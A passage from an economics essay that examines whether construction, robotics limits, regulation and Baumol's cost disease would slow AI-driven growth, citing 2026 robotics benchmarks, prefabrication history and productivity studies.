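A slowdown in technology could also explain the timing. Most major construction machines, such as bulldozers, cranes and concrete mixers, have existed since the 1950s. Goldman Sachs found that machinery rose from 4 percent of construction costs in 1948 to 12 percent in 1968, then slipped to 10 percent in the 1970s and stayed there. The postwar boom may therefore have come partly from a single wave of mechanisation, which would have ended even without new land-use rules.

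Construction companies do very little research. Over the past fifty years, listed US construction firms have spent 0.04 percent of their revenue on research and development, compared with 3.58 percent in manufacturing. Their suppliers have not made up the difference. D'Amico and colleagues found that patenting by manufacturers that supply builders fell sharply after 1980 relative to patenting by other manufacturers. Builders have also gained little from computing. Only 5.6 percent of recent construction patents involve software, compared with 39.7 percent of recent patents in other fields.

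Peng estimates that technological change has added 0.8 percentage points a year to construction productivity growth since 1965, compared with 1 to 1.3 points in other industries. Over the same period, productivity fell by 0.6 percent a year in construction and rose by 1.6 percent in the wider economy, a gap of 2.2 points. Slower technological change explains only 0.2 to 0.5 points of that gap. Adding the effect of regulation would bring the explained share to roughly half, and errors in measuring prices probably explain some of the rest.

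Low spending on research may also be a consequence of the other problems. A firm that builds ten houses a year cannot recover the cost of a laboratory. New technology has not always helped enough, since construction costs kept rising after drywall, power tools and trusses became standard.

### Prefabrication as a test

Prefabrication tests these explanations because it moves work to a controlled site where workers can repeat the same tasks. Goldman Sachs reports that prefabrication supplied about a third of new US homes each year at its peak, between 1960 and 1970, and supplies about 5 percent now.

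In 1969 the US housing department, HUD, launched Operation Breakthrough to expand factory-built housing. The programme paid for more than 2,900 prototype homes at nine sites, including concrete and wooden modules and units made largely of metal or plastic. HUD then planned 25,000 subsidised homes, of which companies had completed 18,000 by March 1976. *Operation Breakthrough* (1976), a review by the federal auditor GAO, concluded that the programme had introduced builders to new materials and techniques but had not proved that most of the methods could sell. HUD later published an explanation that blamed the government for promoting technologies it had no plans to buy for itself.

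Operation Breakthrough contributed to a national code for manufactured homes, which removed one of the main obstacles to mass production because a factory could build to the same standard for every state. Manufactured homes also cost about half as much per square foot as other new homes. But local governments use planning rules to restrict or ban them, and often confine them to places far from schools, transport and jobs. The Lincoln Institute's *Manufactured Housing at a Crossroads* predicts that local zoning, finance and public acceptance will decide whether the industry grows.

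Factories that make more conventional houses have had a different problem, which is that they save little money. Their homes must meet codes that vary from state to state, and Rekhi and Reardon note that inspectors check them on the building site instead of in the factory, where workers could correct mistakes more easily. The saving in labour has to cover transport, stronger frames and the cost of an idle factory during slumps.

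Katerra, founded in 2015, was the most ambitious recent attempt to solve these problems. It planned to design buildings, manufacture the parts and assemble them on site. Burugupalli's *Trouble in Katteradise* reports that it raised $2 billion and reached a valuation of $4 billion in 2019. It had about 8,500 employees at its peak but collapsed in 2021. One critic told Construction Dive that it had "tried to boil the ocean" by buying and merging many companies at once. Katerra had also expanded into Saudi Arabia and India, and the pandemic halted several of its projects.

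Katerra's failure has so many possible causes that it is weak evidence against factory construction. Kell Jones and Jacqui Glass argue in *Why Katerra's demise shouldn't deter construction's innovators* that the collapse was predictable but does not mean construction can never industrialise.

Sweden is better evidence, because prefabrication succeeded commercially there. About 85 percent of its single-family houses and 30 to 40 percent of its apartment buildings come from factories. The government's Million Homes Programme, which relied heavily on prefabrication, built a million homes between 1964 and 1974. According to Offsite Builder's *The Nordic Track*, the programme got Swedes used to factory-built houses. Wood Central also cites high labour costs and harsh weather, which make indoor work more attractive.

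Sweden's experience with prefabricated houses suggests that building on site is not the main reason for construction's poor productivity. In *Should US homebuilders emulate Sweden?*, Potter examined official Swedish price and cost indices and found little sign that prefabrication had raised productivity or lowered costs for single-family houses. The evidence for apartments was somewhat better. Rekhi and Reardon are more favourable, but they report a gain of only 10 percent over traditional methods at the Swedish sites they visited. They also found that buyers in Japan willingly pay more for factory-built homes because they consider them safer and better made. Factories there may be improving quality more than they reduce costs.

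Prefabrication has shrunk in the United States for two main reasons. Manufactured homes are cheap, but many places do not allow them. Other factory-built homes face fewer restrictions, but they save too little money to make up for the risk of owning a factory.

Both conditions can change. Bisnow's *Modular Housing Gains Financial, Legislative Boost* (2026) reports that lenders and new laws have reduced the hurdles for developers in Southern California. Data centres may suit prefabrication better than houses do, because each needs large amounts of similar power and cooling equipment. *Modular approach can speed data center construction by 30%* (Martucci, 2026) takes its estimate from Flex, a manufacturer with a commercial interest in the method. The 30% refers to construction time, so the saving in labour could be larger or smaller.

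### Which causes AI could remove

House factories rely on specialised equipment, which pays for itself only if it repeats the same job many times. A robot that could do varied work on an ordinary building site would not need that repetition, and nobody would have to ship finished rooms there. The disappointing record of prefabrication is therefore only weak evidence that such robots, if engineers can build them, would fail. It is better evidence about obstacles that do not depend on who does the work, such as zoning.

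The table sorts the proposed causes by what might remove them. "Cheap intelligence" means AI that can do office and design work but cannot handle materials. The sorting is an inference from the mechanisms above, and no study has tested it.

| What could remove the cause | Cause | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap intelligence | Bespoke designs and poor coordination between subcontractors | AI could draw every building in full detail and reschedule crews when plans change |
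| Cheap intelligence | Underestimated risks and lessons lost between projects | AI could compare each bid with the records of thousands of earlier projects |
| Cheap intelligence, in part | Little research | AI could develop new methods, but people or robots would still have to test them physically |
| Capable robots | Varying sites and short production runs | One robot could do many different jobs, so its cost would not depend on making identical houses |
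| Capable robots | Bulky products | Robots could work on site, with materials that are easy to ship |
| Capable robots | Inexperienced crews during booms | Manufacturers could copy a skilled robot faster than firms can train a person |
| Neither | Land-use rules and slow approvals | AI could prepare applications, but officials and neighbours could still refuse them |
| Neither | Restrictive building codes | AI could check designs against a code, but only governments can change it |
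| Neither | Liability for failures | Better testing would reduce the risk, but someone would still have to bear it |
| Neither | Slumps in demand | Demand depends on incomes and interest rates, though robots that can switch to other work would lose less |

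## Whether physical and regulated work will still resist capable AI

Robots that could do varied work on an ordinary building site would remove several causes of construction's stagnation, but they would not speed up planning approval. Premise 2, the claim that resistant sectors will keep resisting far more capable AI, therefore requires forecasting both what machines will be able to do and whether people will buy, permit and accept them.

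### Four reasons a job resists automation

A job can resist automation because machines cannot do it, firms are not organised to use them, rules forbid their use, or customers want a person. To help tell these reasons apart, we can ask what would still keep a person in the job if a machine as good as a skilled worker went on sale tomorrow.

Rewiring an old building resists automation mainly because it is technically difficult. An electrician has to find unrecorded cables, push new ones through wall cavities by touch and make connections in cramped boxes. Jones expects people to keep doing work like this for several decades, a view that Peter McCluskey quotes and disputes on the blog Bayesian Investor. If a machine could do the job, most owners would probably use it. An inspector might still have to approve the result, but inspectors already check electricians' work.

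A plastering robot might save very little on a subcontracted building site, even if it worked perfectly, because the contracts and schedules are based on human crews. The plasterer may have four employees and too few jobs to keep the robot busy. If the robot finishes three days early, the painter still comes the following week.

A doctor's power to prescribe comes from the law. Even if an AI system chose the right drug more often than the doctor, a pharmacist could not dispense the drug without a prescription from someone legally allowed to write one.

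Jones also gives the example of running a kindergarten classroom. The job is technically hard, and many parents would want a human teacher even if a robot could safely calm, feed and dress twenty small children. That preference may not cover the whole job, since the same parents may not care who cleans the room or orders the paint.

Most jobs combine several of these obstacles. Many places license electricians, and many set a minimum number of adults per child in a kindergarten, so a robot that could do either job would still face a legal obstacle. The obstacles also disappear in different ways. A developer that trains one robot to rewire buildings can copy the software to every similar robot, whereas firms reorganise one at a time, each government changes its own laws, and some customers may always want a person to do the work.

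### Moravec's paradox

The classic argument that physical work is technically hard to automate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest to give a computer. Computers at the time could play good checkers but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Moravec's explanation was that animals have evolved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how much processing they take. He argued that abstract reasoning is much more recent and people are not especially good at it, so a machine has less to match.

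If this is right, AI could do every office job long before it could do a plumber's. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, builds the idea into a model of economic growth. In the model, computers can take over all of a task once

Q > αL

where Q is the amount of computing available each year, α is the computing it takes to replace one hour of human work and L is the number of hours people work on the task. Bara's numerical example sets α ten million times higher for physical work than for cognitive work and lets Q grow by about 22 percent a year. Computers can then do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

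The lag of about 80 years depends on only two numbers, the size of the gap and the growth rate of computing. If computing doubled every year, the lag would shrink to 23 years. The estimates Bara cites also allow a much smaller gap, in which physical work needs only 100 times as much computing as cognitive work. With yearly doubling, physical work would then be automated less than seven years after cognitive work. Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing could automate, which people would do forever, but the model includes these tasks by assumption, without evidence that they exist.

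### What robots can do in late 2026

Recent results suggest the gap is closer to the small end of that range, because AI systems built for cognitive work have turned out to be good at controlling robots. Until this autumn, the best robot controllers were mostly vision-language-action models, which developers train specifically to turn camera images and instructions into movements. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general language model. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the results after five rounds "astonishingly good".

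Formal tests have since shown the same trend. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best controller completes at least 80 percent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in the company's ranking. However, Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

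One of the new tests, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), checks whether a model can cope with an unfamiliar room. Models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. It could keep only the notes and code it had written.

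Simulations leave out much of what goes wrong with real cloth, cables and worn gears. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on the firm's earlier test with physical robot arms, and the firm is already preparing harder tasks. The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, which attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

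Google DeepMind has taken its own vision-language-action model into car factories. Parada (2026) introduced the model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, it controlled the hands and arms of Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, while a second model kept track of the job. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a 96 percent success rate.

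Whether a 96 percent success rate is good enough depends on what happens after a failure. If the rate applies to each part, only about two-thirds of ten-part containers would be free of errors. But if the robot notices its mistakes and a person can correct them quickly, that person would handle only one part in 25 and could look after many robots. 宋 (2026) points out in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that the companies did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or the speed of the line. The trial therefore shows that a humanoid can do this job in a real factory, but not that it is cheaper than a worker.

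The same model is much less reliable at many other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates of 100 percent for picking up pastries with tongs, 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and 40 percent for folding trousers. The previous model picked up the pastries 5 percent of the time and never succeeded at the other two tasks, so the remaining failures are weak evidence about what robots will be able to do in a few years.

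*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots acting without human control were already delivering food and moving goods around warehouses in February 2026, but that most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects remained in the laboratory. The main exceptions were simple warehouse jobs. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, and Amazon's Vulcan picks items as different as books and bags of sweets. Commercial users expect high reliability, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

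| Task | Setting | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking or unloading goods in warehouses | Commercial use | Over 99% | Rivière and Denain |
| Sorting car parts | Trial on production lines | 96% | EconoTimes |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Real robots in tests | 52% | 智东西 |
| 16 tasks with two arms | Real robots in tests | 41% | 量子位 |
| Folding trousers | Real robots in tests | 40% | 智东西 |

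Low speed is a smaller problem than low reliability. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. A robot that takes three times as long but works 20 hours a day does almost as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift, while one that takes ten times as long does only as much as a person does in two hours.

### Machines on building sites

Construction robots are at an earlier stage than warehouse robots. Rivière and Denain describe most current machines as specialised for a single step, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying. A building site changes every day, so it is harder to arrange around a robot than a warehouse is. A bricklaying robot also leaves the wiring, plumbing and finishing to people, so even a perfect one would save only a small part of the labour of building a house.

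The AI products that contractors now use on building sites mostly help people manage the work rather than replace crews. ITPro's *How tech is changing the construction industry* describes hard-hat cameras, made by the company Buildots, that record a site so that software can compare it with the plans. The British contractor Sir Robert McAlpine has used them on more than 260,000 square metres of projects. The US contractor Turner Construction used sensors to find out when two tower cranes in San Diego were idle, and was then able to remove one early. Most of the evidence for the benefits of such tools comes from the companies that sell them.

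Builders of repetitive projects may benefit from AI first. Alim Uderbekov, whose company sells AI for building shops, told ITPro that about 80 percent of the building process is the same from one McDonald's to the next, compared with perhaps 20 percent for two skyscrapers.

Rewiring an old building is hard for the same reason as other site work, and it also requires finer movements. In one experiment that Rivière and Denain cite, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100 percent success, taking 27 seconds for each. Flexible cables are harder to handle because they twist and sag, but the Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids connect them to battery packs with 99 percent reliability. Both robots worked on connectors that were easy to reach. As of February, no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and the view is poor.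 Wiring inside an old wall is harder still, because nobody knows exactly what the wall contains.

Small error rates also add up in electrical work. Suppose rewiring a house takes 100 connections. A robot that gets each one right 96 percent of the time would complete the whole house without a fault less than 2 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it would do so about 90 percent of the time. Testing can find many bad connections before anyone closes the wall, so the faults that matter most are those that neither the robot nor the inspector notices.

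### Whether AI that can do remote work could run robots

Binder claims that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some of those jobs already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Such an AI would need only a body, and Binder thinks adequate bodies already exist. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but engineers had to program every motion in advance because the arms could not see or think.

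The best evidence that capable AI could do physical work is that people already do some of it by remote control. Since the late 1940s, they have used remotely operated machines to handle radioactive material, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. A job that a person can do through a machine from another room is already remote work, so AI that could do all remote work could do it by definition. The argument is weaker for jobs that nobody can do by remote control. If an electrician could not rewire an old house through a robot because its fingers cannot feel a cable behind the plaster, a more intelligent controller might not be able to either.

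Binder replies that intelligence can compensate for crude hands. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Businesses can also redesign tools for machines, for example by attaching a drill to a robot arm so no fingers have to grip it. That should work well in a new factory, but old buildings were designed around human hands and will stand for decades.

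Tests of Google DeepMind's previous robot model, released in July 2026, support both the objection about dexterity and Binder's reply. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that robots with five-fingered hands screwed in a light bulb in 36 percent of attempts and tied a rubbish bag in 44 percent. Robots with simple grippers succeeded at precise insertion in about 90 percent of attempts. In The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said that true dexterity was still a distant goal.

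Robots also lack training data. Language models learned from text already on the internet, but no comparable record exists of the forces and movements in manual work. Rao said robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. Better general AI may reduce this problem. According to 智东西, Google DeepMind used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated copies of real scenes, generate thousands of practice runs and work out from videos why a robot had failed.

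Another objection is that skill at one task often fails to transfer to another. Rivière and Denain call this the main bottleneck. The company Physical Intelligence taught a robot to open a door with a key, but did not show that it could open a different door. An electrician's robot would work in a different building every week. The simulated humanoid test measures part of this ability to transfer skills, because the models have to work in scenes they have not practised in, but the tasks stay the same.

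Planning a movement is also different from controlling the motors. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed at driving a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for the robot. Binder's conclusion could still hold, since a firm can combine a language model with such a controller. But AI that can do office work will not automatically have low-level motor skills, and developers will have to train those separately.

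McCluskey expects all this to take only a few years. He predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of Jones's hard tasks that economic growth requires. He argues that robot software now mainly needs more computing and data, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. He allows that people may still care for dementia patients or play professional sport. Much of his case assumes that AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks will extend to physical ones, and in early 2026 there was little evidence for this. The results since September are better evidence, although they cover only three months.

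Experts have also underestimated robots recently. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought household robots were 15 years away, published a set of challenges that included hanging up a shirt and opening a door with a key. Robots beat the test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. However, Physical Intelligence's robots averaged only about 52 percent on these challenges, which is too unreliable for household use.

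### How fast factories could make the robots

Unlike software, which developers can copy in seconds, each robot has to be manufactured. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how quickly output could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that demand and money were practically unlimited and that people still ran the factories.

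| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible yearly output by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years | no estimate |
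| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

The 2030 projections assume that the breakthrough comes at the end of 2027. New factories would then take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though US car makers could convert existing plants in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 workers, which is not many for a large industry, and about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

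The scarcest parts of humanoid robots are precision reducers, gears that turn the fast, weak spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Each robot needs 20 to 40. If robot makers bought the world's entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many as in 2025. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could increase production 10- to 30-fold under strong demand, because making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking. Hands with many small joints would need far more reducers, so robot production could grow faster with simple grippers.

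The forecast is also uncertain because the recent growth in the number of humanoid robots started from almost nothing, and most buyers have wanted them for research or marketing. Past emergencies are another guide to how fast production can grow. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, even with wartime funding.

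Given these numbers, robots could not replace manual workers overnight, but the change need not take decades. If factories made 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and output then doubled every year, they would have made another billion by early 2037. This calculation leaves out any help from the robots themselves, which could shorten the wait.

The price of robots would probably not hold back buyers for long if the robots worked and the law allowed them. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour that costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks, but this assumes it does useful work at human speed day and night. A robot four times slower than a person, working 20 hours every day, would do 35 hours of human work a week and pay for itself in about seven months, before maintenance and supervision costs.

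### Firms that have to change first

Useful machines have often spread slowly even when they were profitable. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes the best-known case. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and did not pass half until around 1920, nearly four decades after the first power stations opened. A factory that replaced its central steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out new buildings around the flow of work.

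*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lags were shorter for newer technologies.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defend a modern form of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones. Running a building site is open-ended. A manager has to decide whether a late delivery matters, which subcontractor to believe and when to stop work, and may not find out for months whether the decision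 was right.

Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. Electric motors required a new kind of factory, but a firm can hire an electrician without redesigning anything. A robot that could read poor drawings, telephone the painter and work around an unfinished wall could join a subcontracted site without the site being reorganised. On this view, much of the apparent organisational resistance to automation is technical, because firms have to reorganise only around machines that cannot adapt to them.

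This reply depends on AI that can do the whole job. As long as robots can do only some of the work, firms have to divide tasks between people and machines, rewrite contracts and decide who corrects mistakes. Adoption could therefore be slow in the next few years and still be fast later. Binder also points out that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. That comparison applies more to office software than to construction, since anyone can try a chatbot for free, whereas a contractor has to buy a robot and trust it near people.

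### Licences, liability and permits

Laws can keep people in a job long after machines could do it, but how much they limit output depends on what they require. Suppose a doctor can write 30 prescriptions a day, or check and sign 200 that an AI system has prepared. A law that requires only the doctor's signature allows nearly seven times as many prescriptions per doctor, while one that requires the doctor to examine every patient in person allows a much smaller gain. Many licensing rules could therefore remain in force while machines took over most of the work.

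Legislators can also change who may prescribe. About half of US states let nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) prescribe without a doctor's supervision. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot programme in which an AI system from Doctronic can renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Renewals are much easier than new diagnoses, but the programme shows that a government can loosen a strict licensing rule before AI can do the whole job.

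Liability can slow automation even where no law forbids it. If a robot wires a house badly and the house burns down, the owner could blame the contractor, the robot's manufacturer or the developer of its software. Insurers set prices from records of past accidents, and a new machine has no such records. They may charge so much at first that contractors keep using human crews, which delays the records that would bring prices down. A large manufacturer could avoid this delay by accepting the liability itself, if it was confident enough in its robots.

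Planning permission also limits how much robots can speed up construction, because projects need approval whether people or robots build them. If a project takes two years to approve and two years to build, robots that halve the building time shorten the project by only a quarter. Even instant construction would leave the two-year wait for approval. AI could help officials read applications faster, but it could also help neighbours write better objections, so its effect on approval times is uncertain.

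### Competition between firms and states

Binder accepts that regulation will slow the use of robots but argues that competition will keep regulation from stopping it. If one US state bans robot factories, investors can build in a neighboring state, which then collects the profits. If the United States gives up the technology and China does not, China will soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless every other country also gave up robots. The temptation to allow them would grow as the countries that did so became visibly richer and better armed.

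Competition between firms could weaken organisational resistance in a similar way. An old contractor may never reorganise, but a new one that owns robots and employs no subcontractors could offer lower prices and take the old contractor's customers. This process has worked badly in construction so far, where small firms have survived for decades and productive places have gained little market share. But new firms had no worker-like robots to build a business around, so they had much less to gain from competing.

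The history of land-use rules is a stronger objection to Binder. For half a century, places with strict rules have lost residents, jobs and tax revenue to places with looser ones, yet many have kept their rules. Homeowners who vote for those rules often benefit from higher house prices, while the people who would have moved in cannot vote there. A robot ban could last for the same reason if the workers it protected were well organised and its costs fell on outsiders. Military rivalry is different because a national government cannot ignore a neighbour whose arms factories double their output every year or two.

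Competition is also much weaker where customers cannot buy elsewhere. If one country banned robot-made steel, its manufacturers would suffer because they compete with foreign firms that can buy the cheaper steel. A ban on robot kindergarten teachers would not create this competitive pressure, since parents cannot import childcare. Electricians and doctors are mostly shielded from foreign competition too, although patients can travel or consult a foreign service online.

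Local rules on robots constrain some kinds of construction more than others. A family that works in San Francisco needs a home nearby, whatever the rules there. The owner of a chip plant or data centre can choose among many states and countries, and has a strong reason to build where robots can legally do the work.

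## Baumol's cost disease: why slow sectors take a growing share of spending

If machines take over factories while people still run kindergartens, childcare will become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, even if teachers work exactly as they do now. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, and the effect is now called Baumol's cost disease. It is the best-known way a slow sector can hold back a whole economy, so it bears on premise 3, the claim that the rest of the economy cannot do without what the slow sectors produce.

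### One wage, two sectors

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided an economy into a slow sector, where output per worker stays constant, and a fast one, where it grows at a constant rate r. He attributed the difference to the role of labour. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing them. In teaching or live music, the labour is what the customer pays for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half person-hours to perform, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce that.

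By this test, construction should resemble manufacturing, since few buyers care how many hours it took to build a house. Baumol's account of why sectors stagnate therefore fits construction badly. The rest of his model still applies, because it doesn't depend on why a sector is slow.

The two sectors affect each other through wages. Workers can change jobs, so employers in both sectors must eventually pay about the same. As productivity rises in the fast sector, wages rise there too, and the slow sector has to match them or lose its staff. The labour cost of one unit is the wage divided by output per worker. In the fast sector both rise together, so the cost stays the same. In the slow sector only the wage rises. The relative cost is

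C₁ / C₂ = (b / a) e^(rt)

where C₁ is the cost of a unit of the slow good, C₂ is the cost of a unit of the fast good, a and b are output per worker in the slow and fast sectors at the start, and t is the number of years since then. The ratio grows without limit. If r is 2 percent, it doubles every 35 years.

The effect on growth depends on how buyers respond to the price. Suppose they insist on equal quantities of the two goods. At first, 100 workers each make one unit, so 50 work in each sector and make 50 units of each good. Productivity in the fast sector then rises tenfold. About nine workers now make 91 units there, and the other 91 workers make 91 units of the slow good.

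| Units per worker in the fast sector | Workers in the slow sector | Units of each good | Price of one slow good, in fast goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 67 | 67 | 2 |
| 10 | 91 | 91 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 100 | Unlimited |

Labour is the only cost in this economy and everyone earns the same, so the slow sector's share of spending equals its share of workers, which rises from 50 to 91 percent. Output can at most double, because even if the fast good took no labour, 100 workers could make only 100 units of the slow good.

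Baumol's formula for the growth rate of total output is r / (1 + Ke^(rt)), where K is the initial number of slow-sector workers per fast-sector worker. Here K is 1. If r is 10 percent, the economy grows by 5 percent a year at first. After 23 years, when productivity in the fast sector has risen tenfold, it grows by only 0.9 percent a year.

The slowdown would be worse if workers could not move into the slow sector. With 50 workers still in each sector, the economy would make 500 units of the fast good and 50 of the slow one, and buyers who want equal quantities would have no use for 450 of the 500. In the *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief prove more generally that total productivity in their model grows faster when workers can move into slow sectors than when they have to stay put.

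### When buyers cut back

Equal quantities are an extreme assumption, and Baumol also considered a case in which buyers divide their spending evenly instead. As the slow good becomes more expensive, they buy relatively less of it. Fifty workers then stay in each sector, the fast one makes 500 units, the slow one still makes 50, and growth does not fall at all. (In terms of the elasticity of substitution, equal quantities correspond to σ = 0 and equal spending to σ = 1.)

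Baumol expected families to keep paying for college because good jobs required a degree, so education would absorb a growing share of their income. He thought theatres and fine restaurants might shrink to a luxury trade. Large private mansions had almost disappeared already because they cost so much to run.

US construction looks more like the case of equal spending. Its share of GDP stayed fairly steady after 1970, even though its prices rose much faster than prices in general, if the official deflator is right. Buyers may have chosen to build less as prices rose, or land-use rules may have stopped them from building more.

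### How large the drag has been

Nordhaus tested these predictions in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), using data on US industries from 1948 to 2001. The data closely matched the prediction about prices. Among the 28 industries with the most reliable output data, each additional percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.97 points less price growth. As Baumol had assumed, wages hardly depended on an industry's own productivity, and consumers received at least 95 percent of the productivity gains through lower prices.

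The assumption that industries' real outputs stay in proportion fit the data much worse than the assumption that their shares of spending stay constant. One extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with about 0.76 points of extra growth in real output, so people did shift their purchases towards the goods that became cheaper, but not enough to keep spending shares constant. Industries with slow productivity growth tended to take a rising share of spending, though this relationship was only marginally significant. The US economy was therefore somewhere between Baumol's two cases.

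Productivity growth in the whole economy is roughly the average of growth in each industry, weighted by the industry's share of spending. Nordhaus used this to estimate the drag on growth. Total factor productivity would have grown by 1.49 percent a year over the period with the spending shares of 1948, but by 0.85 percent with those of 2001. Using other periods and measures, Nordhaus found gaps between 0.27 and 0.89 percentage points, which he summarised as slightly more than half a point a year.

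A newer estimate is less than half as large. In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) compared actual growth from 1949 to 2019 with what growth would have been under the industry shares of the early postwar years. Nordhaus compared the first year's shares with the last year's, which gives a bigger number because it measures how far the economy had shifted by the end. The newer method is a better measure of how much growth the United States actually lost. The loss was still considerable, since without it TFP would have been 18 percent higher in 2019.

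| Study | Place and period | Growth lost per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | United States, 1948–2001 | slightly more than 0.5 |
| Duernecker and colleagues | United States, 1949–2019 | 0.24 (TFP), 0.16 (labour productivity) |
| Hennessy and colleagues | 16 European countries, 1995–2020 | little or none |

The European result comes from Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor, in *Productivity growth in Europe*. They too found that prices rose faster in industries with slow productivity growth, but the industries with fast growth gained a larger share of spending. The period they studied is short and the mix of industries changed little, so there was little drag to find. They also twice give Nordhaus's estimate as 0.05 points, a tenth of the figure Nordhaus reported.

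All these estimates depend on official productivity figures for services, which are often less reliable than those for construction. *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement* (2025) reports that measured TFP in health and education fell substantially in Britain and Finland between 1995 and 2020, but argues that such figures can be seriously misleading. Statisticians often value public services at what they cost to provide, so if a hospital cures more patients with the same staff and budget, its measured productivity doesn't rise. Such errors make slow sectors look slower than they are and their drag on growth look larger.

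The drag in the United States has also become smaller. Duernecker and colleagues estimate that it reduced annual TFP growth by 0.48 percentage points in the 1980s and 0.13 in the 2010s. They expect it to remain limited, partly because goods production is already down to about a fifth of the economy, leaving few workers to move out of it. They also find that households treat fast-improving and slow-improving services as substitutes. AI could make this forecast wrong if the services that keep improving slowly are the ones for which people accept no substitute.

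*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over the next decade. The cost disease reduces this gain only slightly if consumers switch readily between goods, or if workers and capital can move between industries. The projection assumes that AI makes people about 30 percent more productive at the tasks it helps with, so it is a poor guide to the effects of AI that could replace workers altogether.

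Recent hiring resembles the pattern Baumol's model predicts. According to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025), employment in health and social care has grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023. But Haver Analytics attributes most of this growth to ageing populations and treatment backlogs, which would have increased hiring even if productivity had grown equally fast in every sector.

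### Richer people, substitutes and sectors that change

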